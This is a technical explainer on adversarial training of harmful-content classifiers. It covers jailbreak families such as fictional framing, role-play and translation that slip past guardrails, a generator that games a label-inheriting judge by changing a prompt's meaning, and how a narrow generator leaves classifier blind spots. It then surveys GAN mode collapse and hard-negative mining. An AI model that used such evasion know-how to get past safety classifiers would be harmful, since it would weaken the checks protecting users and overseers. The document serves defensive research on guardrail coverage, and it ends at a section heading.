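# Mode collapse in generators that train harmful-content classifiers, and the blind spots it can leave

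## The training loop: generator, classifier and judge

A harmful-content classifier is a model that labels text harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use an input classifier to check the user's prompt before the chat model reads it, and an output classifier to check the reply before the user reads it. Papers also call these models guardrails or guard models. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a family of open input classifiers, a system can use the verdict to allow, block, log, reroute or escalate the request. The classifier is separate from any caution the chat model learned in training, so a company can update or recalibrate it without changing the chat model.

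A classifier can miss a harmful prompt (a false negative) or wrongly flag a harmless one (a false positive). False positives often come from vocabulary. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a classifier that relies on the word "bomb" may flag. The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. At those error rates, if one prompt in a thousand were harmful (an invented figure), a million prompts would produce 95 false negatives and about 43,000 false positives. Benchmarks collect difficult cases, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false positives, but the imbalance explains why a developer can't simply make the classifier more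 sensitive.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks to the training of the company's next model, which was reported the same day (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

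Jailbreaks are harder for a classifier to catch than obviously harmful requests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes a jailbreak in two steps, in which someone crafts a prompt that elicits a harmful response from a model and a judge then checks the response against the harmful goal. The underlying request stays the same while its presentation changes. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a classifier, lists harmful prompts that the classifier let through, and several of them wrap the request in a long fictional narrative or a role-play persona. Prompts that share a strategy, whatever their wording, form an attack family, such as fictional framing or translation into another language.

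### One round of the loop

Labeled examples of jailbreaks are scarce, and attackers keep changing what they write, so developers use a second model, the generator, to write prompts meant to make the classifier err. A judge, which may be a model or just a rule, decides the correct label for each generated prompt. Developers add the prompts the classifier got wrong to its training data, then update both the classifier and the generator.

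*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of this loop. Its classifier, DuoGuard, has half a billion parameters. The researchers start with about 2.1 million labeled seed texts from public datasets, some harmful and some harmless. In each round, the generator, an 8-billion-parameter language model without the usual safety restrictions, takes a seed and writes eight new versions of it in a chosen language. The classifier from the previous round labels all eight. The researchers add only the versions it gets wrong to the training data, then retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged set.

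The generator learns from the same eight versions. Deng and colleagues use direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. Here, a version that fooled the classifier is marked as better than one that did not. A seed yields a pair only if the classifier got some of its versions right and others wrong. The update makes the generator more likely to write texts like those that fooled the classifier. The next round then starts with both models changed, an alternation called co-training. Because the seeds include harmless texts, the loop finds harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flags as well as harmful ones it misses.

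In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the scheme to Chinese, generating four rewrites per seed. They added the whole first batch of rewrites to the training data, including those the classifier would have labeled correctly. When they later built preference pairs for the generator, they favored rewrites that fooled the classifier and scored at least three out of five for quality.

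These papers give the judge less attention than the generator and the classifier, though the loop depends on it just as much. In DuoGuard the label comes from the seed. The generator receives one instruction for harmful seeds and another for harmless ones, and each rewrite inherits the label of its original. This rule takes little work to apply, and the labels stay correct as long as the rewrites keep the meaning. But a generator trained to raise the classifier's loss can do so more easily by changing the meaning while the label stays the same. This happened at Apple when Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, rewarded a generator only for raising that loss. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a check that returns 1 if a disguised prompt still carries the original harmful intent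 and 0 if it does not, and a disguise that scores 0 never counts as a success.

Judges make mistakes too. Yu and colleagues had four language models vote on the labels in their dataset and used a fifth to break ties, which should remove some errors but not those that all the models share. *GLiGuard* reports benchmark labels that are hard to defend, such as a "harmful" label on a prompt about wiping out the competition. After an adjudication, *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of its classifier's apparent misses to wrong benchmark labels. The developers were reviewing their own classifier and had a reason to reach that conclusion, but the *GLiGuard* examples make it plausible that some of the misses were not real errors.

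A generator gets the same reward whether the classifier or the judge made the mistake, so it is risky to evaluate the finished system with the judge used in training. *Peer Pressure* (2026) uses different judges for training and evaluation. The training judge is one of the two classifiers that come with HarmBench, a collection of harmful test requests, and the evaluation judges are built on different data. HarmBench forbids optimizing against the classifier it reserves for reporting results.

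### Two meanings of "hard negative"

Papers on this loop often call the examples it produces "hard negatives", a phrase with two meanings. In classification, a harmful prompt is usually called a positive and a harmless one a negative. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore uses "hard negative" for a harmless prompt worded much like a harmful one, and its developers wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory in their policy. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) also uses the phrase for examples of the negative class, whether or not any classifier has misclassified them.

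The loop trains the classifier on "hard negatives", which Ilin and colleagues use to mean generated prompts that the classifier gets wrong, whether it misses a harmful prompt or flags a harmless one. They add these prompts to the training pool. The term is awkward because a missed harmful prompt is ordinarily called a positive, and because it doesn't distinguish between the two errors. A training set full of missed harmful prompts pushes the classifier toward flagging more, while one full of wrongly flagged harmless prompts pushes it toward flagging less.

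### The loop as a min-max problem

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ its true label and $\theta$ the parameters of the classifier. The usual loss is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. If the classifier gives a harmful prompt a 90% probability of being harmful, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 10%, the loss is 2.30. The generator supplies a distribution $q$ over labeled prompts, and the two models push the expected loss in opposite directions:

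$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training the classifier lowers this expectation by changing $\theta$, while training the generator raises it by shifting $q$ toward prompts that the classifier gets wrong. $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of distributions that the generator can reach. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is small, the inner maximum can be low even for a classifier that does badly on prompts that those distributions don't cover.

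Training a model on the worst inputs an opponent can find predates language-model guardrails. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard min-max form in 2017, for image classifiers. Their inner maximization ran over small changes to an image's pixels, so the permitted attacks were exactly defined and could be explored by gradient search. Attacks in text are harder to define and search, because a jailbreak may share almost no words with the plain request it disguises. The result of the inner maximization therefore depends on how well the generator finds attacks.

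Deng and colleagues add a term to the objective:

$$\min_{p_\theta}\;\max_{p_\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the generator's distribution over rewrites $\tilde{x}$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution of a fixed reference generator. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator has moved from that reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing alone, and that the alternating updates converge to it for a suitable $\beta$. They interpret this to mean that the classifier at equilibrium detects every possible harmful input as well as it can.

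One condition of the proof bears directly on narrow generators. The generator's distribution must be "non-degenerate", meaning that every possible text has a probability of at least some fixed $\alpha>0$ when averaged over the seeds. A language model gives every string some probability above zero, so it meets this condition on paper for a small enough $\alpha$, but a training run works from samples. Eight rewrites of each of 2.1 million seeds come to roughly 16 million texts, and an attack family with a probability of one in a billion would most likely appear in none of them. The proof also treats the two models as freely adjustable distributions, which makes the problem convex on one side and concave on the other. This structure isn't guaranteed when the problem is expressed in terms of neural network weights. The theorem is sound for an idealized game, but it doesn't establish what a real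 generator will cover.

### Classifiers and chat models

Much of the evidence on adversarial training against a generator comes from a similar training loop in which the defender is the chat model itself, with no separate filter. Developers fine-tune the chat model until it refuses the generator's prompts. Success is measured differently for the two kinds of defender. Qi and colleagues count an attack on a classifier as successful when the prompt keeps its harmful intent and the classifier labels it harmless, and an attack on a chat model as successful when the reply fulfills that intent. A prompt can pass the classifier and still draw a refusal or a useless reply from the chat model, so a success rate against one kind of defender can't be converted into a rate against the other.

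Another kind of false alarm occurs when a chat model trained too hard on jailbreaks starts refusing harmless requests that resemble them, such as a role-play preamble followed by an innocent question. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter chat model refused such prompts in 17.5% of sampled replies.

Qi and colleagues argue for the external classifier because safety fine-tuning can degrade a chat model's other abilities and developers have to repeat it for every new model. They are presenting their own classifier, but it is hard to dispute that one filter can be moved between chat models. The choice of defender matters less for the question of narrow generators. Both setups reward the generator for getting past the defender, so findings about what generators do under that reward should carry over between them better than the defenders' scores.

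### What a 99% block rate leaves open

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the defender. It has no meaning without a stated set of attacks. For a classifier $f$, a set $D$ of harmful requests and a pool $S$ of disguise strategies, the definition that Qi and colleagues use amounts to

$$R(S,f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(S)}\;C(x,\pi(x))\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[f(\pi(x))=\text{harmless}\big]$$

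where $\Pi(S)$ contains every sequence of strategies from the pool, $\pi(x)$ is the disguised request and $C$ is the intent check. The pool appears as an argument of the function. Adding strategies to $S$ can raise $R$ and can never lower it, although the classifier has not changed at all. The maximum also means that one success among many tries counts in full. If each try had an independent 5% chance, ten tries would succeed about 40% of the time, so a rate per attempt and a rate per request can differ eightfold for the same classifier.

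Suppose real attackers use ten attack families equally often, but a generator produces only one of them, fictional framing. Researchers call this concentration on a few kinds of output mode collapse. The generator's coverage, the share of families it produces often enough to train on, is one in ten. After some rounds the classifier stops 99% of the generator's prompts. It has seen no examples from the other nine families, and suppose it stops 40% of those. Each of the nine is then a blind spot, a region of inputs where the classifier errs consistently because it had few or no training examples there. Real attackers would get through about 54% of the time. A second classifier, whose generator covered all ten families, might also stop 99% of its generator's prompts. The two classifiers would then have the same figures from their own training loops, although attackers would get past the second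 only 1% of the time.

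## Why GAN generators collapse onto a few outputs

Researchers first studied mode collapse in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced as a way to produce realistic images. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image came from a set of real photographs and not from the generator. The discriminator takes the classifier's place in the training loop, but it separates real images from generated ones. GAN developers want the generator and usually discard the discriminator after training, while guardrail developers keep the classifier.

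A mode is a dense region of the data, such as the photographs of one kind of object. Let $p(x)$ be the density of real images and $q(x)$ the density of the generator's images. The GAN objective is again a min-max problem:

$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D}\;V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

At any single image $x$, the discriminator's output contributes $p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

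$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

If real images are three times as dense as generated ones at $x$, the best output for $D$ is 0.75. $V$ does not constrain $D$ where neither kind of image occurs.

Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $V=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are the same. So the best generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, with every mode in its right proportion, and the discriminator can then do no better than output ½ everywhere.

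According to this analysis, mode collapse shouldn't happen. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $q$ converges to $p$ if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and training adjusts $q$ directly. Real training adjusts network weights instead, so the proof has the same gap as Deng and colleagues' theorem. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that a generator could collapse if developers trained it too much without updating the discriminator, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario".

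### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose the discriminator stays fixed while the generator improves. The first term of $V$ doesn't involve the generator. The second is an average of $\log(1-D(x))$ over the generator's images, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value it includes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]\;\ge\;\log\Big(1-\max_{x}D(x)\Big)$$

The generator reaches this minimum only by putting all its probability where $D$ is highest. If $D$ has a single highest point, the best generator turns every noise input into that one image. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) proves this result, which several earlier papers had relied on without proof. It also adds conditions that guarantee $D$ has a highest point, namely that $D$ is continuous and the space of images is closed and bounded.

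The real data $p$ influence the generator only through $D$, so when $D$ is fixed, nothing in the generator's objective rewards matching the variety of the data. The same holds for a generator rewarded only for fooling a harmful-content classifier. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each ordinary generator update as "a partial collapse towards a delta function", which is a distribution with all its mass at one point.

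Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes mode collapse in terms of the order of the minimum and the maximum. In $\min_G\max_D$, the discriminator is optimized against each candidate generator. If a generator produced only one image, the discriminator would learn to reject it, so the generator does better by varying its outputs. In $\max_D\min_G$, the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator, and its best strategy is to produce only the single point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The usual training procedure takes small gradient steps for both networks, in turn or at once, which corresponds to neither order. Developers hope it will behave like the first, but according to Goodfellow it often behaves like the second.

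$V$ can have the same value under both orders. Barnett showed that when a discriminator outputs ½ for every image, $V$ stays at $-\log 4$, the ideal value, whatever the generator produces. A generator that has matched the data perfectly could therefore collapse at that point and not be penalized until the discriminator changes.

For some years, researchers had an alternative explanation: that the Jensen-Shannon divergence caused mode collapse. Some divergences mostly penalize a model for omitting real data, others for producing unrealistic data, and a model trained on the second kind might be expected to drop modes. Goodfellow gave two reasons to doubt this explanation. GANs trained with a loss of the first kind still selected a small number of modes. Also, a divergence of the second kind favors as many modes as the network has capacity for, but GANs often produced fewer. Both observations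 suggest that the training procedure is the cause, and the experiments on forgetting described below support this.

### A worked example with two clusters

Suppose that the real images fall into two equal clusters, A and B, and that the generator produces only images from A, as varied as the real ones there. All its probability lies in a cluster that holds half the real data, so $q(x)=2p(x)$ throughout A. The optimal discriminator then outputs

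$$D^*=\frac{p}{p+2p}=\frac{1}{3}\ \text{ on A},\qquad D^*=\frac{p}{p+0}=1\ \text{ on B}$$

$V$ is about −0.95, compared with the ideal −1.39, so the objective does show that something is wrong. The discriminator outputs 1 on B because training supplied only real images there. It never had to distinguish real B images from fakes, so any fake placed in B would pass.

A generator can stay in A even though images in B would get a perfect score, because gradient descent only shifts each generated image slightly in whichever direction raises $D$ nearby. Inside A, the optimal discriminator is flat at ⅓. Between the clusters there may be no real or generated images, so the formula leaves $D^*$ undefined and the network's output there depends on how it extrapolates. If that output is also flat, the generated images receive almost no gradient and stay where they are.

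If the discriminator's output rises toward B, the gradient moves nearly all the generated images from A to B together. The optimal discriminator then reverses, giving ⅓ on B and 1 on A. Moving only half the images would have solved the problem, since $D^*$ would then be ½ on both clusters, but a shared gradient can't easily separate one half from the other.

Training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step would restore the order $\min_G\max_D$, but early GAN researchers found that this can stop the generator from learning, because $\log(1-D)$ becomes nearly flat when the discriminator confidently rejects every fake. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to minimize $-\log D$ instead, which gives a strong gradient for images that the discriminator rejects.

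*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* tested that substitute in 2017. The experiment trained a DCGAN, a widely used GAN built from convolutional networks, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. At each point it froze the generator, trained a new discriminator from scratch and measured the gradient the generator would have received. As the discriminator improved, the gradient grew quickly and became noisier, and updates based on it made the images worse. Goodfellow, by contrast, thought the discriminator could safely overpower the generator, since $D$ estimates the ratio of densities correctly only at its optimum. He acknowledged, though, that extra discriminator steps did not usually bring a clear improvement.

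### Mode hopping and the discriminator's forgetting

The standard demonstration of mode collapse uses eight small clusters of points arranged in a circle, each drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a circle of radius 2 and a variance of 0.02 for each cluster, so neighboring clusters are about eleven standard deviations apart, with essentially no data between them. The task is trivial for a person and for most statistical methods other than GANs.

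When Metz and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on this ring, its generator never put substantial probability on more than one cluster at a time. It produced points in one cluster until the discriminator rejected them, then moved to another, and went around the circle without settling. With this behavior, called mode hopping, the generator visits every mode over a long enough run, but its output at any moment covers only one eighth of the data.

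The point-mass argument doesn't fully explain hopping, because the generator returns to clusters where the discriminator had already learned to reject its output. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, traced this return to catastrophic forgetting in the discriminator, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill when they train only on a new one. Each discriminator update uses real images and the generator's current fakes, but not its earlier ones. In their run on the eight clusters, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generator's fakes from step 3,000 as real.

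Thanh-Tung and Tran drew arrows showing the direction of the generator's gradient, and these also confirm the account of the two-cluster example. The arrows pointed away from the current fakes in nearly parallel lines, whether or not real data lay in that direction, so almost all the fakes moved together. The collapse in turn makes the forgetting worse. When all the fakes sit in one small region, the discriminator can separate them from distant real data with a crude rule about location, without learning what real data look like.

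Thanh-Tung and Tran showed where the crude rule comes from using a simple case, with one real point at zero on a line and one fake to its right. They proved that, for a small discriminator network, the optimal output falls steadily from left to right, so a fake to the left of zero would score higher than the real point. When they added one old fake on the left to the training data, the discriminator's output peaked at the real point and the oscillation shrank to a small fluctuation.

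Liang and colleagues, who arrived at the same idea independently, measured the forgetting on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They saved batches of 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals during a GAN's training, then trained a new discriminator on the batches in order. After each new batch, the discriminator's accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply. This probably overstates the effect in a normal run, because they trained the discriminator to convergence on each batch, but Thanh-Tung and Tran found a similar effect in ordinary training. Over 190,000 steps, the scores of fixed fake digits moved between real and fake, seemingly at random.

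If forgetting causes the hopping, making the discriminator forget less should reduce it. Liang and colleagues added elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for recognizing earlier fakes. On the ring, they measured diversity and quality with a single score, which is about 7.87 for the real data. Ordinary GANs averaged 2.8 over ten runs, with a wide spread between runs, and GANs with the best penalty setting averaged 7.7. The gains on photographs were smaller. On image captions, the penalty improved fluency, but the generated sentences overlapped with one another slightly more.

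A simpler remedy is to store old fakes and keep training on them. Thanh-Tung and Tran considered this impractical for images because the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. Deng and colleagues' guardrail loop keeps its earlier examples, which should protect their classifier from much of this forgetting. However, the stored examples can only come from modes the generator has already produced.

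### How researchers detected the missing modes

Missing clusters are easy to see on a two-dimensional ring, but with photographs, looking at samples can mislead. Metz and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found no obvious difference in visual quality between versions that differed measurably in diversity. They pointed out that dropping modes can even make samples look better, because the generator devotes all its capacity to the most typical images.

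Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a way to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. They used the birthday paradox, the fact that a room of only 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. For a generator that produces $N$ images equally often, a sample of $M$ contains a duplicate with probability

$$P(\text{duplicate})\approx 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{M^2}{2N}\right)$$

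If half of all samples of size $M$ contain a duplicate, then $N$ is about $0.72\,M^2$. Arora and Zhang used the rounder estimate $M^2$.

A GAN almost never repeats an image pixel for pixel, so the test counted near-duplicates as repeats. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample, and a person decided whether any pair showed the same image. For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, samples of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. This puts the number of distinct faces it can generate below roughly 160,000, while its training set had more than 200,000 images. A mixture of three generators did no better. ALI, a design that trains an additional network to map images back to noise, needed samples of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which gives an estimate of one million distinct faces.

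The figures are rough. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a 2018 review, reports estimates of 640,000 and one million from a later version of the study, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the ranking. A generator that produced one face 10% of the time and millions of others rarely would also fail the test quickly, though Arora and Zhang reasonably counted such unevenness as a failure too. A better similarity measure could only find more duplicates, so the estimates are upper bounds for this procedure.

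Arora and Zhang also tested a GAN that generated CIFAR-10 images by class. They found duplicate cars and frogs in samples of only 50, which implies about 2,500 distinct images of each. Finding duplicate airplanes and ships took samples of 500, which implies about a hundred times as many distinct images. A single estimate for all classes would have hidden this difference. The duplicates looked quite different from the closest training images, so the generator had not simply memorized its data.

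The birthday test estimates how many distinct images a generator can produce, but it can't identify what is missing. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for the missing content in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, using a segmentation network that assigns every pixel to one of 336 object classes. They compared the area covered by each class in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture.

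Bau and colleagues then took real photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for the closest image that the generator's later layers could produce. The reconstructions showed plausible scenes without the objects. For example, large human figures were replaced by more of the church or bedroom behind them. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a 2025 survey, still reports as the main result that GANs tend to omit a difficult class entirely rather than draw it badly. Someone inspecting the output would therefore see no badly drawn people that might reveal the problem. The method relies on a predefined list of 336 classes, so it would miss an omission that matches none of them.

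### Remedies and what they left unsolved

Most of the well-known remedies for mode collapse date from 2016 to 2018. They are now mainly of historical interest because diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of image generation, but each remedy acts on a different part of the mechanism that causes collapse.

Minibatch discrimination gives the discriminator each image along with measurements of how close it is to others in the same batch. A discriminator that scores one image at a time can't detect that all the images are alike, since each may be realistic. Because the discriminator receives these measurements for both real and generated batches, it can treat unusual similarity as evidence of a fake. Goodfellow reported that the method reduced collapse enough for other defects to become more obvious, such as animals with the wrong number of body parts. The evidence was the appearance of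 the samples, not a count of recovered modes. Small changes in how developers computed the similarity also caused large drops in performance.

PacGAN, which Zinan Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017, achieves a similar effect more simply by having the discriminator score several images together as a pack. In the two-cluster example, a quarter of real pairs come entirely from A, compared with all of the collapsed generator's pairs. The discriminator's optimal output for such a pair is $\tfrac14/(\tfrac14+1)=\tfrac15$, lower than the $\tfrac13$ for a single image, and with packs of four it falls to $\tfrac1{17}$. Packing therefore penalizes collapse more heavily. However, the generator can still raise its score by switching to B, because a pair drawn entirely from B would score 1 until the discriminator's next update.

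Unrolled GANs deal with the order of moves directly. Before each generator update, Metz and colleagues simulated $K$ future training steps of the discriminator and evaluated the generator against the result:

$$f_K(\theta_G,\theta_D)=V\big(\theta_D^{K}(\theta_G,\theta_D),\,\theta_G\big)$$

Here $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ are the weights of the two networks, and $\theta_D^K$ are the discriminator's weights after the simulated steps. The generator's gradient passes through the simulation, so it accounts for how a change in the generator affects the discriminator's response. Just training the discriminator for $K$ extra steps would leave that effect out. On the ring, a GAN with ten simulated steps quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

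For a harder test with a known number of modes, Metz and colleagues combined three handwritten digits into each color image, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 images from each trained generator and counted the combinations that appeared at least once. A generator that produced every combination equally often would produce each one about 26 times, so chance explains hardly any of the missing combinations.

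| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No simulated steps | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

*Average number of the 1,000 combinations recovered, from Metz and colleagues.*

Ten steps raised the smaller model's count more than tenfold but still left two thirds of the combinations missing. With the larger discriminator, a single step appeared to do harm, though the variation between runs was large. Metz and colleagues had chosen small networks because GANs of reasonable size recovered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. The table therefore shows that the method helps weak discriminators, but gives less evidence about full-sized ones. The computation per training step also rises in proportion to $K$, and by the end of 2016 nobody had scaled the approach to ImageNet, a much larger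 and more varied image collection.

The Wasserstein loss replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Barnett compares the two measures on a pair of parallel line segments a distance $|\theta|$ apart. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ at every separation above zero and so can't be used to tell which way to move them. In the two-cluster example, half the probability must move from A to B. The optimal discriminator is now a score with a limit on its slope, and it rises steadily across the empty gap where the original discriminator was undefined.

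That solves the problem of missing gradients, but against a fixed score, the generator still does best by putting all its outputs at the highest-scoring point. The generated images in A also all receive the same push toward B at first, and only a quick update of the discriminator can pull some of them back. Thanh-Tung and Tran cite a proof that the two networks in a Wasserstein GAN can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

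Bau and colleagues compared three GANs that generate bedroom photographs. The Wasserstein GAN matched the real mix of objects worst, producing too few beds, curtains and cushions. Its distance from the real statistics was 428, compared with 23 for StyleGAN, a newer design. The architectures differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, but it does show that a Wasserstein loss isn't enough to prevent omissions.

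### What later theory added

In their work on forgetting, Thanh-Tung and Tran found that when training went well, each real image sat at the top of a wide hill in the discriminator's output. The gradients then moved generated images in different places toward different hills, so the images spread out instead of all moving in one direction. Gradient penalties, which discourage steep changes in the discriminator's output, help create such hills.

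The width of the hills affects collapse. With a weak penalty, Thanh-Tung and Tran obtained narrow hills surrounded by flat ground, where generated images received almost no gradient, and a mild collapse persisted even though the discriminator was not forgetting. Forgetting and collapse reinforce each other, but preventing forgetting doesn't guarantee an end to collapse.

Generators can also collapse when training converges, because the discriminator has limited capacity. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 2017 that, against a discriminator of size $n$, a generator can bring the objective within $\epsilon$ of its optimum while producing only on the order of $n\log n/\epsilon^2$ distinct images, even if the real distribution contains vastly more. These images need not be copies of the training data, so a check for memorization wouldn't reveal the shortage.

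Arora and Zhang looked for this effect by training DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator and applying the birthday test to each. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then leveled off. The trend matches the theorem, though they called the experiment crude and other parts of the network may have caused the plateau. According to the 2018 review, the later version of their study extends the theoretical result to BiGANs. That family includes ALI, which had the highest diversity estimate in the face experiment. In both standard GANs and BiGANs, a generator can omit most of the data even when the training loss is close to its optimum.

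## Earlier systems that trained a classifier on generated hard negatives

Researchers in several other fields kept the classifier and used the generator only to produce difficult training examples before guardrail developers did the same. Some of the failures these researchers measured also apply to text classifiers.

### When the hardest examples ruin training

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google to recognize faces. It turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, so that photographs of the same person lie close together. Each training step compares an anchor photograph with a positive (the same person) and a negative (someone else). The loss is

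$$L=\max\big(0,\;d_{ap}-d_{an}+\alpha\big)$$

where $d_{ap}$ and $d_{an}$ are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative, and the margin $\alpha$ is 0.2. Most negatives are already far away, so their loss is zero and the network learns nothing from them. Schroff and colleagues generated no faces. They searched batches of about 1,800 photographs for negatives that still produced a loss.

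Schroff and colleagues found that choosing the hardest negative, the stranger's face closest to the anchor, could collapse the network early in training, so that it gave every photograph the same embedding. This collapse happens in the model being trained, whereas mode collapse happens in a generator. Collapsing can lower the loss. If $d_{ap}$ is 0.5 and $d_{an}$ is 0.3, the formula gives a loss of 0.4, but if all embeddings are identical, both distances are zero and the loss is only 0.2.

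They remedied this by using semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. The loss on such a triplet is between 0 and 0.2, so a collapse would increase it.

In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020), Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues later derived why the hardest negatives disrupt training. When two images have nearly the same embedding, a change to the network's weights moves both, so pulling the anchor toward its positive drags the nearby negative along. The same kind of shared movement keeps a GAN's fakes together. Xuan and colleagues changed the loss so that, when the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, training ignores the positive and pushes the negative away. This let them train on the hardest negatives and improve on the best earlier image-retrieval results for datasets in which images of the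 same class vary widely.

Mislabeled photographs are a second problem under either loss. A photograph of one person filed under another name will look like a different person with a very similar face, so a search for the hardest negatives will find it. Schroff and colleagues warned that mislabeled and poor-quality photographs would dominate such a search across the whole training set.

### A generator that chooses the negatives

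In *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation*, Bose, Ling and Cao (2018) replaced the search with a trained generator. One of their tasks was completing a knowledge graph, a collection of facts such as "a dog is a kind of animal". The usual training method compares each true fact with a false one made by swapping in a random entry. Most random swaps are absurd ("a dog is a kind of teaspoon"), and the model soon has little to learn from them. Bose and colleagues drew some swaps from the random sampler and the rest from the generator, which they rewarded for choosing entries that raised the model's loss.

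The generator tended to concentrate on a few entries. In a typical GAN this leads to oscillation, but here adversarial training stalled. The generator picks from a list, so no gradient can pass through its choice, and it learns only from the rewards for entries it has sampled. Once it stops sampling the other entries, it gets no signal when their rewards rise. The random sampler then supplies the only useful negatives.

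To prevent this, Bose and colleagues added a penalty based on the entropy $H$ of the generator's distribution $g$, which measures how widely it spreads its probability:

$$R=\max\big(0,\;\log k-H(g)\big)$$

With $k$ set to 10, a generator that always picks the same entry has an entropy of zero and a penalty of 2.30. A generator that chooses evenly among ten or more entries has no penalty. In the paper's comparison of variants, every version with the penalty clearly outperformed the version without it.

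The generator also made a labeling problem worse. A swap in the example above can produce "A dog is a kind of mammal", which is true but would be labeled false. A random sampler rarely produces such cases, but a generator rewarded for high loss can learn to produce them, because a good model rates them as true and gets a large loss. Bose and colleagues looked up each generated fact in the training data. If they found it, they left it out of the model's update and gave the generator a large penalty. The lookup can't catch true facts that are missing from the graph.

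On a standard test, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.527 with random negatives to 0.792 with generated ones. This score is 1 when the correct answer always comes first and ½ when it always comes second. The correct answer appeared in the top ten about as often as before (0.947 and 0.945), so the gain came from ordering the most plausible candidates better. Another model, ComplEx, had already reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.941 without this generator, which suggests that the choice of model mattered at least as much as the negatives.

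### One generator and ten in outlier detection

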